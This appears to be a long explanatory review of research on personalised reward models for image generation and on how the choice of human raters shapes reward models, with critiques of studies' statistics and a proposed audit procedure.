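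A community may care about details that a general reward model misses. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes separate scoring models for three disability organisations, which represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States.

Each organisation first collected 400 photographs that showed its members as they wished to appear. One held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 others over three months. A designated leader then rated AI-generated images, usually about 300, from 1 to 5. For the blind community, a good image might show a learner with their hands correctly placed on a braille device, studying beside sighted classmates, even if the device was imperfectly drawn.

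The leaders rated images one at a time because they found many comparisons hard to make. For example, they could not consistently say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look like a child was worse than one that left out the disability altogether.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the multimodal model Phi-4 on each leader's ratings, then tested it on 90–120 new images rated by that leader. The rank correlations were 0.22 for the blind community, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature community and 0.50 for the American one. The best existing metric scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 for the same communities. None of these gaps was significant after correction for multiple tests, but all three fine-tuned copies clearly beat Phi-4 without fine-tuning.

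The leader of the blind community rated some images again six months later. Most changes were by one point, and some were made because the leader noticed a problem missed the first time, such as a blindfold on a blind person. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, compared with 0.24 between the scorer and the leader on the test images, so the scorer has considerable room to improve. It could in principle exceed 0.54, because both rounds contain random variation. If that variation is independent, a model that predicted the leader's stable opinion exactly would reach about 0.7 against a single round.

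The tuned model can still be useful as a filter. When the researchers kept only images with a predicted score of at least 4, they retained 20–50% of the poorly rated images and 69–90% of the well-rated ones. With the untuned model, they kept nearly all the images. But these tests measure agreement with one leader. Other members helped define good representation but did not rate the test images, so the results don't measure how much opinion varies within a community.

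### How an image model receives user information

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by the prompt. Many such models use cross-attention, which weights the words in the prompt by their relevance to each part of the picture.

Each part $i$ of the picture produces a list of numbers called a query, $q_i$. Each word $j$ produces a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. The closer the match between query and key, the more weight the word gets:

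$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of each query and key. For the prompt "a red kite over a beach", the area where the kite belongs might put a weight of 0.6 on "kite", 0.3 on "red" and 0.1 on everything else. A user embedding can supply extra keys and values, so that the picture also draws on the person's taste.

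Personalised preference fine-tuning of diffusion models (PPD) has a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, compare pictures that a user liked and disliked, according to *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The resulting embedding feeds additional cross-attention layers, which developers train with the image version of DPO. Because the embedding comes from a general model, a new user doesn't need one trained from scratch. In a later reproduction for *Personalize at Test Time*, the vision-language model had 72 billion parameters and used four past choices from each user.

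### Premier

A vision-language model's summary may leave out details that matter to an image generator. *Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead learns each user's embedding by training the generator on images that user liked.

In each training step, the program mixes a liked image $z_0$ with random noise $z_1$ to get $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + tz_1$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise. The network then predicts the direction from image to noise:

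$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t, c, e_u, t) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $e_u$ is the user embedding. Training adjusts $e_u$ to make these predictions more accurate, so it comes to represent what the liked images have in common. Unlike DPO, this loss needs no rejected images.

Premier also uses cross-attention, but the words of the prompt provide the queries and the user embedding provides the keys and values. Each word gets its own adjustment, so a person's taste can affect "sky" differently from "car".

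At first, user information had little effect on the generator's output, much as the embedding sometimes had little effect on VPL's reward model. Wang and colleagues added a second loss that makes the adjustments for different users less alike. Without it, the average score for matching a user's taste fell from 0.689 to 0.450, close to the 0.395 scored by the generator with no user information. Giving this loss too much weight also lowered the score, because it makes users' images more different without making them better suited to each person.

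The main training used 1,000 people with 40–80 examples each. For a new user with eight images, Wang and colleagues keep the existing embeddings fixed and learn how to mix them, which means learning 1,000 numbers instead of about 31,000. This worked better than learning a new embedding when a user had fewer than eight images. The method depends on a varied training population. With only 100 training users, the score in a smaller test fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

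Fitting Premier to a new user took 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, while training a separate add-on to the generator for each person took 1.2 hours. The add-ons scored slightly higher on taste, 0.710 against 0.689, but followed prompts less closely. In one example, an add-on produced two aeroplanes when the prompt asked for three. Premier stores 61 kilobytes per user, compared with 10.7 megabytes for an add-on, but its shared parts take up 1.8 gigabytes, so it saves storage only with more than about 170 users.

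### Borrowing from people with similar taste

Dunlop and colleagues personalise image editing by sharing information between users. In their example, someone who decorates rooms in a rustic style always adds a stone fireplace and a worn leather sofa. Similar users often add wooden ceiling beams too, so the system can suggest beams to someone who has never asked for them.

Their method, collaborative DPO, doesn't tune the image model. It tunes a language model that writes editing instructions, such as one to paint a sofa hot pink, and a separate image model carries them out. The method works as follows:

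1. Build a graph that links each user to the colours, styles and objects they like or dislike.
2. Use a small neural network to turn each user's links into an embedding.
3. Place the embedding before the language model's prompt, where it takes up the space of eight tokens.
4. Train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected instructions.

For a choice made by user $u$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(u) + \frac{\lambda}{\sum_v w_{uv}}\sum_v w_{uv}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v).$$

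The second part trains on the same choice, but with the embeddings of the three most similar users, $v$. The weight $w_{uv}$ measures similarity, and $\lambda$ is 0.15, so the neighbours have much less influence than the user. P-DPO similarly reuses each choice, but for a single generic user.

The similarity measure may be flawed because it counts the attributes linked to both users, and these links include dislikes. Taken literally, the formula would count neon colours as something in common between a user who loves them and a user who hates them.

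New users can join without further training if they list their likes and dislikes. A user with no history and no close neighbours gets a generic edit. Dunlop and colleagues warn that the system may also narrow the range of styles people see.

### Fitting a reward when the user asks for an image

PAT, the method in *Personalize at Test Time*, learns a reward for each person and leaves the image generator unchanged. A vision-language model first labelled 50,000 images for 512 attributes, such as art style, mood and colour palette. The researchers compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a scoring model to rate any image on each one. A user's reward is then a weighted sum of the 50 scores, much as in LoRe:

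$$r_u(c,x) = (G + b_u)\cdot s(c,x),$$

where $s(c,x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$ and prompt $c$, $G$ contains the weights shared by everyone, and $b_u$ contains this user's differences from them. Training fits both with the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty on large differences.

Suppose images are scored on only two dimensions, colour and detail. Image A scores 1 point higher than B on colour and 0.2 higher on detail. With shared weights of 0.5 and 1, A leads by 0.7, which gives it a 67% chance of winning. A user who dislikes bright colours might differ from the shared weights by −0.9 and 0.1, making their weights −0.4 and 1.1. B then leads by 0.18, and A's chance falls to 46%.

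The program generates an image, calculates how to change the starting noise to increase the user's reward, and repeats this 30 times. Each repetition runs the full 30-step generation process, so a personalised picture takes at least 30 times as much computation as an ordinary one. PPD and Premier do most of their extra computation before the user asks for a picture, and Premier adds about one second per picture.

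For the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by everyone. Personal weights improved predictions even for users with only 11–20 training pairs, although 390 of the 631 had more than 60.

Some of this gain may come from recognising images from the training data. Pick-a-Pic replaces only the rejected image, so one image can appear in several consecutive comparisons. The test held out individual pairs, apparently without keeping each prompt's comparisons together. If so, some test pairs contained images the user had already chosen in training comparisons.

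The fitted weights also don't reliably describe a person's taste. In a test with five synthetic users, PAT predicted about 90% of choices, but it sometimes gave the wrong qualities the most weight. Several scores are correlated, so different weights can produce nearly the same choices.

### A reward model that chooses its own criteria

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes PIGReward, a personalised reward model that needs no separate training for each user. One vision-language model explains each of a user's past choices. A second uses those explanations to select criteria for a new pair of images, scores each image on those criteria, and adds up the scores.

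PIGReward predicted 63.8% of choices on Pick-a-Pic. This isn't directly comparable with PAT's 77.1%, because PIGReward was given only eight past choices per person and was tested on different users. The baseline scores also differ. PickScore, a general reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored 51% in PIGReward's test, while PAT's shared weights scored 69.5% in PAT's test.

Lee and colleagues argue that Pick-a-Pic contains too little variation between users, so they built a new benchmark, PIGBench, from 75 people's rankings. They chose vague prompts and removed sets of images that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. PIGReward was 84.9% accurate on PIGBench, compared with 67.9% for the best model without user information. The reported percentages match fractions of 53, which suggests that the test had only 53 comparisons. If so, PIGReward got 45 right, with a margin of error of about ten percentage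 points. Its lead would probably be smaller on images that weren't selected to divide people.

### Who judges the personalised images

Predicting a user's choices between existing images is easier to test than generating better images, because the dataset already contains those choices. New images have to be judged separately, and most of these studies got those judgements from someone other than the user.

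| Method | What a new user provides | Change to the image model | Who judged the new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD, as reproduced for PAT | Four past choices | Extra layers | GPT-5.5 |
| Premier | Eight liked images | Small added networks | An AI scoring model and 40 experts |
| Collaborative DPO | Likes and dislikes | None | 50 people judging for synthetic users; ten judging for themselves |
| PAT | At least 11 past choices in the test | None | GPT-5.5 |

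For PAT, GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten of their recorded choices, then judged which new image suited it better. Against the ordinary generator, PAT won 63.0% of comparisons, PPD won 58.5%, and adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7%. Scores for general image quality barely changed, so PAT's advantage doesn't seem to come from better images overall. But PAT learned from all of each user's training choices, while PPD learned from only four, which gave PAT an advantage unrelated to its design.

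With about 6,300 images per method, chance is unlikely to explain the 4.5-point gap between PAT and PPD, but a consistent error by the judge could. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o was poor at identifying which language model a real participant preferred, even with a detailed profile. GPT-5.5 is more capable, and researchers could easily check it by counting how often it picks the same image as the users in Pick-a-Pic pairs they have already judged, but *Personalize at Test Time* reports no such check.

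Premier's taste score comes from ViPer, an earlier personalisation project. Lee and colleagues point out that AI models playing users wrote ViPer's user comments. The 40 experts saw six images that a user had liked and guessed which new image that user would prefer. Wang and colleagues also tested four "real-world" preferences, but these were the visual styles of three video games and a cartoon, which are probably more consistent than one person's taste.

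Collaborative DPO relied on synthetic data throughout its training. Dunlop and colleagues generated 3,000 user profiles, each with 48 editing instructions. In the main human study, 50 people read a description of a synthetic user and chose the edit that user would prefer. They picked collaborative DPO's edit 62% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a smaller study, ten people marked their likes and dislikes on a list of 45 concepts and then saw edits of five objects. They preferred collaborative DPO's edit 74% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time for the mug and the bag. Because the participants had listed their tastes directly, this study tested how well the system follows stated wishes, not whether it can learn a person's taste from past choices.

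Lee and colleagues came closer to that test. They used PIGReward's evaluations to tune a language model that rewrites image prompts for each user. The people who had supplied the PIGBench rankings preferred the resulting images to those from the original prompts and from a general-purpose prompt rewriter.

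## How the choice of raters changes the reward model

Different raters give different labels, but the resulting models may not differ noticeably, because many disagreements cancel out over thousands of comparisons. To measure the effect, some researchers tune copies of one model on different people's labels, while others check whose choices finished reward models predict.

### Tuning on one group's ratings at a time

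Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five outputs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. A model without safety training generated the 1,761 outputs in response to prompts about gender. It was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the outputs varied widely in tone.

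Ali and colleagues report that men rated the outputs as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If 30% of women agreed that an output was toxic, about 26% of men would. If 30% of White participants found an output emotionally aware, about 38% of Black participants would.

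The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison between two groups used the same number of ratings from both. GPT-4o-mini rated the tuned models' outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness with a yes or no.

| Ratings used for tuning | Quality measured | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
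| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The first means that tuning on liberals' ratings produced about five more outputs in every hundred that GPT-4o-mini judged to be emotionally aware. The effects were limited to the quality that participants had rated. For instance, tuning on women's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change emotional awareness.

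GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs for emotional awareness, and its scores may match White participants' judgments more closely than Black participants'. The scores therefore don't show that White raters make models more emotionally aware. Two experts agreed with the scores 85% of the time on 50 outputs, but they may have applied the same standard. In a fairer test, members of each group would rate the outputs of both tuned models.

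The significance tests also don't account for chance variation in the ratings. They allow for differences among the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and if they happened to be shown uninformative outputs, every model tuned on their ratings would perform worse. Tuning on random groups of the same size would show how large a difference to expect by chance. Orlikowski and colleagues made a similar comparison by shuffling raters among groups.

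### Keeping, averaging or discarding ratings

About three people rated each output, and their scores differed on 85% of outputs. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these disagreements in the toxicity ratings. The label counts in the table are derived from the size of the dataset.

| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 ratings | −0.242 |
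| Average each output's ratings | 1,761 averages | −0.229 |
| Take the majority, breaking ties at random | 1,761 majority labels | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating per output | 1,761 ratings | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous outputs | Roughly 260 outputs | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filters suppress useful information in rater disagreement.

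The amount of training data could explain much of this. Keeping one rating per output preserves the overall mix of opinions but leaves only a third as many labels. That alone made the result 0.096 worse, slightly more than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority. The unanimity rule left only 260 outputs to train on, so its poor result is unsurprising. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on 260 randomly chosen outputs and comparing the result with training on the 260 unanimous ones.

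The five-point scale probably helps explain why averaging did better than majority voting, since both leave one label per output and so don't differ in data quantity. Three raters who give scores of 1, 2 and 5 have no majority, so the tie-break picks one of their scores at random, while averaging uses all three and gives about 3. With so many ties, majority voting would work much like keeping one random rating, and the results of those two methods are close. Averaging and majority voting both remove the record of disagreement, yet averaging performed almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using the information in every rating, but weaker evidence that a model benefits from training data that shows raters' disagreement.

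Coarser scales also reduced the effect, to −0.225 with three points and −0.198 with two. The two-point version dropped all neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

### Opinions and neutral conversations

Raters might influence a model in ways that go beyond the quality they are judging. If British raters prefer a certain style, a model tuned on their choices about recipes and travel might associate that style with British opinions and start to express those opinions on unrelated subjects.

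A small experiment with PRISM tested for this effect. It used DPO to tune four copies of a 500-million-parameter model, each on about 600 choices by participants from a different country (the United States, the UK, Chile or Mexico). The choices came only from PRISM's open-topic conversations, not its personal or controversial ones. The tuned models then answered questions from international opinion surveys.

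Training a model on the choices of a country's raters didn't reliably bring it closer to that country's opinions. All four models matched American and British opinion better than Chilean or Mexican opinion, probably because of what they had learned in pretraining. The model tuned on British choices was slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the one tuned on Chilean choices. The clearest differences were in style, with the American version using more colons and the British version more question marks.

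This is weak evidence that opinions don't carry over, because a model this small may not learn such associations from 600 choices. It also concerns countries rather than political parties, because PRISM doesn't record political leaning. A stronger test would tune a larger model on the choices of conservatives and liberals who judged the same neutral replies.

### Agreement gaps in nine reward models

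Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited nine finished reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They took pairs of replies that PRISM participants had scored and checked whether each model ranked the pair as the participant had. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs that the model ranked as they did. The gap for an attribute such as religion is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. The table shows averages of the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

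| Attribute | Average gap, in percentage points | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

Li and colleagues name religion, location and ethnicity as the most important attributes, because the differences for these attributes were statistically significant in nearly every model. English proficiency produced larger gaps than location or ethnicity in six of the nine models, but the statistical evidence for those gaps was weaker.

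The gap between the groups a reward model agrees with most and least often tends to grow with the number of groups, and small groups widen it further. If the model's true agreement rate is 65% for each of ten groups, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 15 points with 100 comparisons per group, and almost 5 points with 1,000. Li and colleagues use up to ten religious categories, some rare in PRISM, so this effect may explain much of why the gap is larger for religion than for gender. Their significance tests suggest that chance doesn't account for all the gaps, although such tests make the evidence look stronger than it is when one person supplies many comparisons.

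PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, which is a problem because a reward model can agree with one group more than another just because the groups asked about different things. Suppose a reward model agrees with everybody 75% of the time on everyday requests and 55% of the time on controversial ones. If 30% of one group's prompts are controversial, its agreement rate is 69%. If 60% of another group's are, its rate is 63%. This six-point gap is as large as the average gap for location, even though the two groups have identical preferences.

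Li and colleagues report checking their results on another dataset, CIVICS. Repeating the audit on the shared prompts in Community Alignment would remove the difference in topics.

### Equal scores and the FaRM penalty

Li and colleagues also had AI models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written from a non-religious viewpoint averaged −6.33, and those from a Buddhist viewpoint averaged −7.23. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.9 means the higher-scoring answer has a 71% chance of being preferred.

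These scores depend on how an AI model imitates a Buddhist. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models often imitate minorities badly, so a low score may reflect a stereotyped or clumsy answer instead of a bias against Buddhists' real opinions.

To reduce the differences, Li and colleagues propose Fair Reward Modeling, or FaRM. It takes pairs of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ written from different groups' viewpoints and minimises

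$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1)-r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the reward model's original parameters. The first term pulls the two scores together, and the second keeps the model near its starting point. With $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss is lowest for a model that gives every answer the same score, which would be useless.

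The table shows the effect on two reward models. The gap is an average over nine attributes, and the other columns give accuracy on parts of the RewardBench benchmark.

| Reward model | Gap, in points | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | 5.9 → 3.4 | 94.4% → 88.8% | 40.8% → 37.8% | 49.9% → 45.4% | 76.4% → 71.1% |
| RM-LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.5 → 3.1 | 91.6% → 81.8% | 84.9% → 73.9% | 92.7% → 87.5% | 94.5% → 86.1% |

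Li and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but the larger model became worse by between 5 and 11 points on every part of the benchmark. A reward model that becomes less accurate for everyone also automatically narrows the gaps between groups. If it agrees with two groups 70% and 64% of the time and then starts choosing at random on half the pairs, the rates fall to 60% and 57%, halving the gap without helping either group. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that had been poorly served, which random errors wouldn't cause. Each group's rate before and after training would show how much of the narrowing came from these gains.

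Equal scores are also a questionable goal. FaRM pushes two answers towards the same score even if members of both groups prefer the same answer. Choi and colleagues' fairness-constrained training is closer to what a developer wants, because it compares how well the model predicts each group's choices.

### Which groups' opinions score highest

If every reward model favoured different groups, a developer could correct a bias by switching to another model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that this might not help. Seven open reward models scored every answer option for 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into shares with

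$$P(\text{option } c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{k} e^{r(q,k)}},$$

where $r(q,c)$ is the score of option $c$ for question $q$, and compared them with the shares of people in each of 60 groups who chose each option.

The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the ranking of groups by closeness of match was similar across models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. Within single attributes, it was 0.91 for income and 0.83 for political party, but only 0.30 for ethnicity. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched groups with stronger political views and certain religious groups less closely.

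Shared training data could produce similar rankings, and three of the seven models come from one project, OpenAssistant. The measure may also contribute. A reward model that scored two options equally would give each a share of 50%, which is 5 points away from a group that splits 55–45 and 30 points away from one that splits 80–20. Any model that scored options about equally would therefore seem to represent groups with mixed opinions well and groups near the political extremes badly. Researchers could check for this by ranking the groups with a model that scores every option equally.

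Elle also told the reward models which group to answer for, in three ways. This barely changed how well they matched the group, and most models did better without the instruction. Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024 from models that are now old, so the rankings may not hold for current reward models.

### Averages that hide opposite biases

A high benchmark score, which is how developers usually choose a reward model, is a poor guide to social bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences that continue the same text, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting that stereotype. Leading models scored the contradicting sentence higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These opposite biases nearly cancelled out in the average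 over all pairs, so a model could look neutral while being biased in every category.

Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, to avoid gender stereotypes less (−0.37).

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that one leading model, given pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, ranked the acceptable action higher only 39% of the time, but did so 99.6% of the time when they added an instruction to the prompt. An auditor who had used only the original prompts would have reported a moral failure in a model that could recognise acceptable actions almost perfectly.

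### Opposite labels, identical rankings

In MultiPref, two experts and two ordinary raters judged every pair of outputs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the experts' labels with the ordinary raters'. The two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs, so the rule for breaking ties could change the result considerably. To avoid this, Jha used only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the ordinary raters did too. On 9.2% of these, the experts preferred one output and the ordinary raters preferred the other. A similar comparison on a smaller dataset gave 8.5%.

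Ordinary variation between people could produce a figure like this even if experts and other raters did not differ. Suppose all raters belong to one population that splits 80–20 on every pair of outputs. If we randomly draw two teams of two raters, and the members of each team agree with each other, the teams will still reach opposite verdicts 11% of the time. Researchers could get a baseline from MultiPref by regrouping the same four raters into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one ordinary rater, and counting how often those teams reach opposite verdicts.

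Despite the reversals, experts and ordinary raters ranked the six language models that wrote the outputs in the same order. Each model's win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons, in which reversals that help the model tend to offset those that hurt it. Changing the raters typically moved a win rate by only about 2 percentage points.

The models also happened to be far enough apart to stay in the same order. Jha estimates that two neighbouring models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of trading places, and that at least one model would move in 28% of repeated samples. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change rises to 86%, and with twenty a change is almost certain.

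Two groups of raters can rank models the same way but give labels that train different reward models. Suppose models X and Y are compared on 100 prompts. On each prompt, one model writes a long answer and the other a short one, and each model writes the long answer 50 times. If ordinary raters always choose the long answer and experts always choose the short one, both groups give each model 50 wins, so the ranking is a tie. But the groups disagree on all 100 labels, so a reward model trained on the ordinary raters' labels learns to favour long answers, while one trained on the experts' labels learns to favour short ones.

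Reversals without a pattern do less damage. If 9% of labels flip at random, a 75–25 split becomes about 70–30, and the reward model still scores the same output higher. It therefore matters for training whether the reversals have something in common, such as length or technical accuracy. Jha suggests that the choice of raters affects reward models but didn't train any. Since every MultiPref pair has labels from both kinds of rater, researchers could train one reward model on each kind's labels and count how often the two rank new outputs differently.

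Jha tested three AI judges, and all three agreed with the ordinary raters more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company that reports how often its AI judge agrees with humans should therefore say which humans it asked.

### An audit procedure

These studies suggest the following procedure for checking whose preferences a reward model reproduces:

1. Decide whose choices the reward model should predict, such as those of a product's users in each country.
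2. Recruit people from every relevant group whose labels played no part in training. Have them all judge the same pairs, with the two outputs in random order, and include disputed topics as well as everyday requests.
3. Show some pairs twice, to find out how often people in each group contradict themselves.
4. Measure how often the reward model agrees with each group, and compare this with the best rate that any single ranking could achieve for that group.
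5. Shuffle the group labels among raters many times, keeping each person's choices together, and recalculate the gap each time. A real difference between groups should exceed almost all the shuffled gaps.
6. Report the results for each topic and type of output before averaging them.
7. Train another reward model on labels from different raters, and look for patterns in the pairs on which the two models disagree.
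8. Tune a policy with the reward model and ask members of each group to compare its outputs with the original model's.

The fourth step can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 80% of people in one group prefer the same output on an average pair, while only 65% do in another group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Best rate for a single ranking | 80% | 65% |
| Reward model's agreement rate | 74% | 62% |
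| Shortfall | 6 points | 3 points |

The reward model agrees with the first group far more often than with the second, but its agreement with the second is closer to the highest level it could reach. To raise its agreement with the second group above 65%, a developer would have to give the model information about individual raters.

Estimating the best rate takes many raters per pair. If a group splits evenly and only four of its members judge a pair, the larger side will contain 69% of those four on average, well above the true 50%. An auditor can reduce this error by using some raters to choose the group's preferred output and the rest to measure what share of them prefer it.

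The audit also needs about 1,400 independent comparisons from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points when agreement is around 65%. If each person judges 20 pairs, that person's choices will probably be correlated, and even a correlation of 0.05 would nearly double the number needed. For a small group, publishing a wide margin of error may be more useful than announcing that the audit found no significant gap.

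### Whom the raters should represent

An audit can show that a reward model agrees with experts more than with ordinary users. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether this is a fault depends on why the developer asked raters, and distinguishes three roles for raters.

Raters who act as extensions of the developer are meant to choose as the developer would with more time. If they choose differently, they have made a mistake, and the developer can overrule them. Raters who provide evidence help the developer learn a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Raters who have authority decide on behalf of the public, so their decisions count even if the developer disagrees.

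| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | People who judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own labels | Usually as error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between raters | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't require agreement | As part of the result |
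| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Don't require agreement | By a rule that people can accept as fair |

How to resolve several disputes about labels depends on the raters' role. Removing raters who disagree with the others makes sense when raters extend the developer's judgement or check facts, but it defeats the purpose when raters are meant to represent a population. When experts and ordinary raters choose different outputs, the experts' label is better for a drug dose, but the ordinary raters' label may be better for finding a tone that most users would like. The Borda ranking that pooled training produces might be acceptable as a summary of the public's views, but a developer who treats raters as authorities has to defend it as a fair way to reach a decision.

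Coyne finds that developers often mix the roles they give raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers, which is consistent with treating raters as extensions of the researchers. But they also asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which treats raters as a source of evidence. Their instructions to raters called for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose standards to apply. One rater could then apply what they took to be company policy while another applied their own values, and their labels would conflict for reasons unrelated to either person's preferences.

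Coyne also warns that a company could use raters to avoid responsibility for its own decisions. It could say that the public had decided how its model should behave, even though it had chosen the raters because they agreed with its staff and remained free to overrule them.

The authority role is the hardest for raters to fulfil. Coyne argues that raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their choices. Balancing a sample by age and gender doesn't meet the first condition by itself, because people who sign up for paid online studies may differ from others of the same age and gender. The second condition depends on company policy rather than sampling.

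Coyne recommends collecting labels for different qualities separately and giving raters a role suited to each. Developers could set the general style, ask qualified people about facts, survey communities about offensiveness, and seek binding public input on political controversies. The case for letting developers set the style is weaker than the others, because verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and users have to read the result. Personalisation is another option. If raters' labels affect only the replies they themselves receive, they don't need to represent anyone else.

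The developer still has to combine the separate labels when qualities conflict, for example when a truthful answer offends many people. Coyne accepts that somebody must decide how much each quality counts, and that the developer then faces the same choice of roles.

The statements from AI labs that Coyne classifies date from 2022 or earlier, so they may not describe current practice. Some companies have since described the raters behind public datasets, including NVIDIA for HelpSteer3-Preference and Meta for Community Alignment. Neither description shows who labels data for the company's own products, or whether those raters are meant to extend the company's judgement or represent its users.
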